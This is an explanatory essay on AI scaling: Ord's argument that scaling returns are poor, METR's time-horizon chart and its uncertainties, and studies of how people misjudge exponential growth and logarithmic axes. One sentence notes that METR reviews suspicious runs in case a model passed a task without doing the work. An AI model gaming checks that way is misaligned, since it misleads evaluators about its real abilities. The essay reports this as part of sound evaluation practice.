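Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, presents the same curves as bad news. Ord defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. He points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew this way. He thinks the 2022 results are even worse news, because their curve flattens even on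 a chart where a power law would be a straight line.

Ord accepts that AI has improved quickly. He argues that the believers in scaling were right because there was so much room to spend more, and companies could afford experiments that no university would have considered. He calls the result "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion depends heavily on how he defines accuracy, because loss is already a logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. On the 2020 chart he uses, a millionfold increase in compute cut the loss from 6 to 3. By his measure, accuracy doubled, but the probability the model typically gave the right token rose twentyfold, from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

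A bigger problem for his measure is that the unpredictability of text sets a floor below which loss cannot fall. By the corrected formula, that floor is 1.82 and Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, so even a perfect predictor would count as only 9% more accurate than Chinchilla. Near the floor, his measure will show very poor returns to compute however well the model learns.

A fairer measure is the distance above the floor, which Kaplan and colleagues had themselves suggested. According to Pearce and Song, that gap shrinks as compute to the power 0.178, or 0.155 with the original constants. They also found that leaving out the floor was one of the reasons the 2020 exponent was so small. The two measures give very different impressions:

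| Increase in compute | Fall in loss, 2020 formula | Fall in the gap above the floor, corrected 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% | 12% |
| 10 times | 11% | 34% |
| 70 times | 19% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 91% |

Halving the gap takes 50 to 90 times the compute, depending on the constants, rather than a million times. The seventyfold increases in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could therefore each have roughly halved the gap if OpenAI had used the best mix of parameters and training text. It did not use the best mix for GPT-3.

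Small reductions in loss can accompany large practical gains. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only about 1% lower than Gopher's, and the measured loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differed in a few other training details.

The part of Ord's argument that still holds is that improvement requires a great deal of compute. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes fifty times the compute, so each successive halving requires a larger increase. The floor is also only an estimate. It is 1.69 under one set of constants and 1.82 under the other, a difference almost as large as Chinchilla's whole remaining gap. Nobody has shown that halving the gap doubles anything a user would care about, and Ord allows that the effects on the world may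 scale much better than the technical measures do.

OpenAI has argued that more compute brings in more revenue, using charts in which both roughly triple each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), by Tremlett and Ord, Ord accepts the figures but doubts that the compute caused the revenue. Rising revenue may instead have let the company buy more chips. He doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

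### Which kind of scaling hit a wall

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that scaling was faltering. OpenAI had used about ten times GPT-4's compute to train a model, later released as GPT-4.5, and was disappointed with the result. These reports were about pre-training, and they didn't show that the scaling law had failed. Ten times the compute should remove about a third of the loss above the floor, but the law doesn't predict whether anyone will notice the improvement. Ord also distinguishes lower loss from useful abilities. He is neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold, but thinks that adding chips to pre-training is yielding fewer useful abilities.

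One reason is a shortage of good text. Under the 2022 rule, using a hundred times the compute requires ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as Llama-3 8B was trained on. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a law has failed for practical purposes once developers can no longer use it to improve models. Its author expects a serious shortage of text for training runs in 2028 to 2030, but says this hasn't happened yet.

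Another reason is that developers found a cheaper way to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that, for a time, training models to reason after pre-training gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

The sceptics of 2025 meant different things by a slowdown. Rohit Krishnan was talking about the return on money spent on data centres, and Gary Marcus about measures he thought were the wrong ones. Ord focused on reinforcement learning, and estimated from OpenAI's charts that it takes 10,000 times as much of it to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute. Early gains were cheap because companies had spent so little on reinforcement learning. Once it costs as much as pre-training, further tenfold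 increases become very expensive. The remaining option is inference compute, which the developer has to pay for again with every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with part of this but finds the evidence for the 10,000 figure weak. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and better training methods can make the slope much steeper. The reply also argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.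 The reply addresses the worry about what today's abilities will cost in a few years, but says less about Ord's main concern, the cost of each new advance at the frontier.

Models have improved a great deal since the first of these reports, including in olympiad mathematics and programming, and they have improved faster with reasoning training than without it. Anyone who took the 2024 reports to mean that AI progress was ending was wrong. The evidence is also consistent with the narrower claim that pre-training alone was no longer producing the gains it once had, because much of the improvement came from reasoning training and inference compute.

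Ord's current forecast is harder to check. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, he expects scaling's boost to AI progress to fall by about half. He allows that new methods may take over as old ones fade, as happened with computer chips. He also thinks benchmark scores have become a worse guide to overall ability, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. When asked in February 2026 whether steady progress through the end of the year would count against his forecast, he said he expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

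## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

Most people don't know what loss measures, and a benchmark score means little to anyone who hasn't seen the test. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, introduced a measure that uses a familiar unit, time. Its chart rates each AI model by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can do, which METR calls the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, has a horizon of about five hours.

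The chart plots time horizons against release dates, and the method does not use compute or loss. The results therefore include gains from pre-training, reasoning training and inference compute, without showing how much each contributed.

METR's time-horizon chart is among the most influential in arguments about AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that commentators have compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They also say it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Unlike carbon dioxide, which can be measured directly with the right instrument, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and its meaning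 depends on how METR calculates it.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success that a program can check. The easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes. A harder task might be training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. The collection started with 170 tasks and has had 228 since January 2026.

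METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

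Next, each model attempts every task about six times, with software that lets it use tools. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took. METR's staff then review suspicious attempts in case the model found a way to pass without doing the work.

Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for any human time, then reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of a task's length has the same effect on the odds:

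ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, H is the model's time horizon and s is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Take an imaginary model with a horizon of 4 hours and assume a slope of 0.6. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At 4 hours the odds are even. A 1-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the odds are 3.3 to 1, a 77% chance. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is 23%. The last column gives the same calculation for a model with twice the horizon:

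| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Success with an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 14% |

The assumed slope is realistic. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56.

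The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a trend. On a logarithmic axis, the points lie close to a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption.

### What the number does not mean

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a story on a British radio station's website, says that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The horizon doubled in that time, but in the table above, doubling the horizon raises success only from 50% to 65% on 4-hour tasks and from 77% to 86% on 1-hour tasks. Someone who gives the model 1-hour tasks would see about 40% fewer failures, a real gain but one that few people would call "twice as good".

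METR's staff have tried to correct such readings. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the method, published a long list of misinterpretations on METR's website. The next month, Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson used the remark as the starting point for an explainer on myths about the chart.

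An AI's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person. The first mistaken belief on Kwa's list is that it measures how long the AI can work by itself. An agent that ran all night and failed would not have a longer horizon as a result. When models succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a model with a five-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five.

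The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, though it is also easy to misread as an even chance on each one. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. A model can therefore do some two-hour jobs reliably and others not at all, and a user can't tell which from their length.

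A model with a four-hour horizon may still be too unreliable for some shorter tasks. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the illustrative curve above, the model succeeds that often only on tasks that take people less than three minutes. Even this figure would be unreliable, because METR has too few tasks to measure the curve near its top. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

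How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, so METR suggests comparing the model to a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. An experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a day of that employee's work. Much of that work also involves other people and has no automatic score. Nor do a thousand one-hour problems make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR means work that can't be divided this way, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes another fault.

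People on social media extended the results to tasks in general, which METR's paper had not done. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus calls this an "unwarranted leap", particularly because developers may have trained models on extra data aimed at software tests. METR's later work supports his objection. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software, but Kwa estimates that its horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

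Human time doesn't always predict difficulty either. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should reflect the hours they take. Yet price didn't correlate with whether models succeeded, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak relationships for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of office work. Where the relationship is this weak, readers can learn very little from a "one hour" horizon about which tasks a model can do.

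### How far to trust a single figure

In December 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random tasks from its collection and refitting the curve, then checking how much the estimate varies. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

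The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the test, the results can't show where it would start to fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released the following month, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

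The improvement didn't last, because the models kept getting better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

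The figures also depend on details of the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The change of tasks in January had larger effects, lowering the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raising GPT-5's from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

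METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, although it usually comes from a handful of people or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the time horizons and found that their intervals became 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them more than six hours, and in the reanalysis, counting such attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR's reason for leaving them out is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

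The 80% horizon is even less reliable. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude. Kwa concedes part of the problem, saying that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought" and that the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit the top and the middle separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore appear to get worse at easy ones.

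With margins like these, readers learn almost nothing from a headline that a new model has beaten the previous record by 20%. Kwa says it makes little sense to care about differences of that size.

### Whether the trend survives

Errors in individual horizons affect the trend much less. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so models would reach any given horizon about two years later at a doubling time of seven months, or one year later at 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, including those that changed the horizons a great deal.

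An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If the experts who estimate those times systematically set them too high, recent models look better than they are, and METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and growth would be faster than the chart shows. The published data aren't enough to settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would be.

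From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about ninetyfold in 32 months, doubling about every five months. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR estimates and the estimates for short tasks are right, the growth would be about 45-fold, with a doubling about every six months. Only a much larger error would make the growth disappear.

The choice of period makes at least as much difference. *Time Horizon 1.1* allows a comparison between the original tasks and the larger collection:

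| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger collection | Growth per year, larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A journalist could honestly report a doubling time of three, four or seven months. METR didn't re-test the oldest models on the new tasks, so the first row of the larger collection uses their old scores. METR thinks the new tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and that this changed the trend slightly. It gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

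Even if the doubling time is right, equal distances along the line may not represent equal progress. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was little harder for models than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement could take a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

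Nguyen and Fithian's method is better than METR's at predicting success on tasks that weren't used to fit it. It substantially changes the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's original confidence intervals. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not dispute the exponential growth. They object to how a stretch of the trend line is interpreted, which matters most for the years around GPT-4. They also warn that adding tasks longer than the current limit of about 30 hours could produce another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one.

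Moss's main criticism is that the four reasonable curves he fitted to METR's data match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR had reported that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Both results can be correct, because METR tested a different set of curves and used models released up to March 2025. Rapid growth up to now is well supported, but the data don't determine which curve to use to forecast future growth.

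### Messy work and judgement

The statistical repairs don't help if the tasks are the wrong ones, and Nathan Witkin uses METR's own data to argue that they are in *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, January 2026). METR scored its tasks for "messiness", a set of features meant to capture how real work differs from a tidy test. On the messiest half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

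The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Success on messy work could also be low but improving rapidly. But Witkin is right that the headline figure describes tidy tasks, and METR largely agrees. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, that models did worse on the messier ones, and that results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of letting a program check it.

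Defenders of the chart often reply that tests in other fields show similar trends. In a response on Transformer, Witkin rejects this argument because those tests share the chart's weaknesses and so don't independently confirm its trend. Many of their estimates of how long tasks take people are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models specifically for them. This training could distort the trend as well as the individual values, since it may have improved models faster on checkable tests than on ordinary work.

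Kwa describes the same difficulty from the test makers' side. If a program can mark a task, a company can use that task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating what models can do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which he calls hard.

METR addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold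 a year.

According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review's article on the update puts more weight on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter because forecasts of runaway AI progress assume that models will take over AI research, which requires choosing a direction long before anyone can check whether it was a good one.

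According to the summary, no test designed by AI was useful. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either way, the models have improved at this work, but METR's staff still don't want to use what they produce.

It also repeats a small mistake, giving the chart's original doubling time as four months. METR's original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. A reader who compared four months with the new figure of 3.6 would think the pace had hardly changed.

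OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in company data. According to MIT Technology Review, people disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's result. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

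The chart cannot show progress on such work well. "Borderline above the bar" is a judgement by METR's staff, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from two such judgements a year apart. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

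## How people read exponential growth, logarithmic charts and very large numbers

Epoch AI's charts of training compute and METR's chart of time horizons both use a logarithmic axis, and readers who want to know where the trend leads have to extend the line. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people extend such trends, first with abstract numbers and later with COVID-19 cases. Almost none of the participants saw anything about AI, so applying the results to AI requires further argument.

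### Underestimating repeated multiplication

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* gives the economists Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria found the bias in 1975 when people extended series of numbers, and Wagenaar and Timmers found it again in 1979 with duckweed spreading across a pond. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that later researchers found the bias even when they paid people for correct answers, and among people with a stronger background in mathematics. People who know least about exponential growth are especially confident in their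 wrong forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers also reported that more data points did not improve people's extrapolations, so showing a longer record on a chart may not correct the bias.

How badly people misjudge exponential growth depends heavily on how the question is worded. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a test of 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, none of them studying science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and answered without a calculator. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

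| Question and correct answer | Growth stated as 26% a day | Growth stated as doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in 30 days (about 1 million) | Median answer 15,000; 90% underestimated growth | Median answer 256,000; 67% underestimated growth |
| Time until 1 million cases (30 days) | Median answer 30 days; 42% underestimated growth | Median answer 30 days; 21% underestimated growth |

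Adding the first day's increase thirty times would give about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 is higher, so the typical student allowed for some acceleration, but only as much as 9.5% daily growth would produce. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes earlier findings as showing that people extrapolate exponentially, but with too small an exponent.

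Doubling times probably help because they turn the problem into counting. Going from about a thousand cases to about a million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is thirty days. Asking how long the growth would take, instead of how many cases there would be, helped even more, though some of that improvement may come from errors looking smaller in days than in cases. A student who answers 40 days seems only slightly wrong, but growth that slow would produce about 180,000 cases by day 30, less than a fifth of the correct number. Thirty days is also a natural guess for someone who doesn't know how to work out the answer.

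Statements about AI can be reworded in the same way. A reader told that "training compute grows fivefold a year" has to do a hard calculation to work out how much it will grow over several years. The reader doesn't have to do that calculation if the statement is "Training compute doubles about every five months, so if the trend holds it will be a thousand times larger after ten doublings, in a little over four years."

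Students also underestimated what a slowdown achieves. Schonger and Sele asked them how many cases would be prevented over 30 days if protective measures cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600, or 82,000 among students who saw doubling times. People could similarly underestimate the effect of proposals to slow AI. If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in compute might fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. After five years of this seemingly modest change, the largest runs would use only about a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have used.

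The students showed the bias even though they knew about it. Among those who had to estimate case numbers, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group expected other people's answers to be too low, yet most of them had already given answers that were too low themselves. Schonger and Sele (2021) found the same pattern in a highly educated sample.

### Short instructions that helped

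Lammers and colleagues had more success with instruction. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. Participants treated the growth as nearly linear rather than simply playing down the outbreak, which would have made their early guesses too low as well.

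In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the other group's, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more strongly. The other group wasn't told the doubling time, so the study can't separate the effect of that fact from the effect of the explanation.

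The third study avoids this problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half also had to write down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were on average 173% higher than the other half's (2.7 times as large), and they were again more supportive of distancing.

Schonger and Sele reviewed earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth and found that some partially reduced the bias while others had almost no effect. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their own attempt worked because the virus threatened people directly and was constantly in the news, which may have made them more ready to understand. If that is right, their three sentences might help less with training compute, which few people encounter in daily life.

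### Reading a logarithmic axis

A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are much better at extending than a curve. But they also have to read the logarithmic scale, which can be difficult.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents Worldometer charts of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a logarithmic axis and the rest a linear one. One question was whether deaths had increased more in the week to 6 April or in the week to 12 April. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Romano and colleagues report that 83.79% of the linear group answered correctly, but only 40.66% of the logarithmic group did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two weeks. The logarithmic curve was flattening,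 so the earlier week looked steeper even though more people died in the later one, and this probably misled them. Steepness on a logarithmic chart shows how fast deaths were multiplying, but many people seem to have read it as the number of deaths.

A second question used an invented disease so that nobody could answer from memory of the news. The gap between the two groups was wider than on the first question. The study's regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. Both groups were about equally confident.

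Participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week ahead. The logarithmic group predicted 71,250 on average and the linear group 63,429. The actual figure was 54,256, so both groups guessed too high, whereas people usually underestimate exponential growth. But by mid-April US deaths were no longer growing exponentially, and the statistical model that Romano and colleagues used to judge the predictions extends the recent trend as a straight line. A linear axis suits that task, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting exponential growth.

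The effects on attitudes are much less certain than the effects on comprehension. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, but were less supportive of closing businesses in the first place and expected to wear masks less often. None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level until the analysis adjusts for other answers, including the comprehension questions and the predictions. The axis had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the chart affected can produce a difference the chart did not cause. A Canadian study by Sevi and colleagues found that the axis had no effect on support for confinement. Romano and colleagues reply that its broad questions may have missed finer effects.

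Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found more consistent effects. In their largest study of attitudes, 891 Americans rated the virus outbreaks in four countries. Those who saw logarithmic axes gave lower ratings for growth, danger, the need for government action and the need for personal effort. In a smaller study of 265 people, the axis affected ratings of growth more than ratings of danger. On a seven-point scale, the average growth rating was 5.3 with a linear axis and 4.5 with a logarithmic one, while the average danger ratings were 5.85 and 5.67.

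Ryan and Evers have weaker evidence on accuracy. In two of the studies, predictions were less accurate with a logarithmic axis, but only in an analysis that they chose after seeing the data. Their preregistered tests found no significant difference, and they explain that those tests handled extreme answers badly. With either axis, people mostly underestimated growth, in 77% of predictions in one study and 72% in the other. In another study, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double, and the axis made no detectable difference.

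In another of Ryan and Evers's studies, some participants watched a 105-second explanatory clip from a Vox video before seeing the charts, and the others watched a painter describe how to paint a landscape. The regression implies that the explanatory clip roughly halved the gap in judged growth between the linear and logarithmic charts. The abstract of the preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, concludes that communicators should use logarithmic charts only when necessary, and preferably with an explanation and a linear chart of the same data. Even then, many readers may not understand the logarithmic chart. In the study with 265 people, Ryan and Evers explained both kinds of chart at the end, and only 43% could then identify the main feature of a logarithmic one.

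### Why the studies disagree

Hutzler and colleagues found that logarithmic axes can improve forecasts. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media in April 2020 and briefed them on logarithmic scales. Each volunteer saw 20 charts showing the first 20 days of five imaginary outbreaks and, for each chart, estimated the number of cases on day 30. The outbreaks grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, and the vertical axis ran to either 1,000 or 10,000.

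At the two slowest rates, estimates were closer to the truth with a logarithmic axis, and at 31% they were nearly right. At faster rates, the logarithmic axis had a clear advantage only over the linear chart that ran to 10,000, where the first 20 days took up a small part of the chart and the line looked almost flat. The linear chart that ran to 1,000 did about as well as the logarithmic ones. A linear chart can therefore hide exponential growth if its scale leaves room for much larger numbers, although the usual warning is about logarithmic axes. For example, a linear chart of training compute that runs up to today's largest models hides the growth among models from a few years ago.

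Researchers at Vilnius University proposed an explanation for the conflict in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023). They suspected that earlier studies had mixed two tasks, describing what a chart already shows and predicting what comes next. They gave 95 students, about half in languages and half in computer science, a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. These are the shares who answered correctly:

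| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of new cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first question, many students misread a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis as 500. The point's value is about 316, because 316 is about 3.16 times 100 and 1,000 is about 3.16 times 316, so the best available answer was 300. Computer science students did no better than language students, and more of them chose 500. Earlier work by Menge and colleagues found that even professional ecologists read linear charts more accurately than logarithmic ones.

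The Vilnius explanation accounts for a good deal, but not for every kind of prediction. When students had to forecast a number instead of choosing a path, they went too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis helps people see that two lines are following the same course, but they still have to turn a height into a number, and there they make the same mistakes as in the descriptive questions. This may also partly explain why Romano and colleagues' logarithmic group predicted too many deaths.

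After a two-slide lesson, the same students answered the same questions again. Among those shown a logarithmic axis, the share who could read the value on one day rose from 35% to 89% in computer science but only from 50% to 58% in languages. Among those shown a linear axis, the share who correctly identified the path the third country would follow rose from 61% to 93%. Some of the gain may come from clearer charts or a second attempt, since the new charts had extra labels and gridlines and no group took the test twice without the lesson. The uneven benefit is still a concern, because a short explanation of an AI chart might mainly help readers who already know some mathematics.

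### Numbers like 10²⁵

None of these experiments asked people to judge a quantity anywhere near the size of a training run. In related research, people placed numbers on a line. According to a 2008 study by Dehaene and colleagues, adults with a Western education tend to space numbers evenly, while children, and adults in some other cultures, tend to space them logarithmically, with larger numbers squeezed together. But that work used far smaller numbers, and people who space numbers up to a hundred evenly may not do so with trillions.

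The names of large numbers can mislead people about how far apart the numbers are. On a one-metre line from zero to a trillion, a billion is one millimetre from zero and a million is a thousandth of a millimetre from zero. Anyone who pictures "million", "billion" and "trillion" as three evenly spaced steps is using a logarithmic scale, perhaps without knowing it.

Powers of ten make it easier to underestimate large differences, because the exponents look like ordinary numbers. 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵, but the gap can look as small as the one between 25 and 26. On a metre-long line from zero to 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold is at the far end, the EU's is 10 centimetres from the start, and GPT-3 is at 3 millimetres. Ratios are more useful than a sense of how large 10²⁵ is, which readers don't need and probably nobody has. GPT-3, for example, used about a thirtieth of the EU figure.

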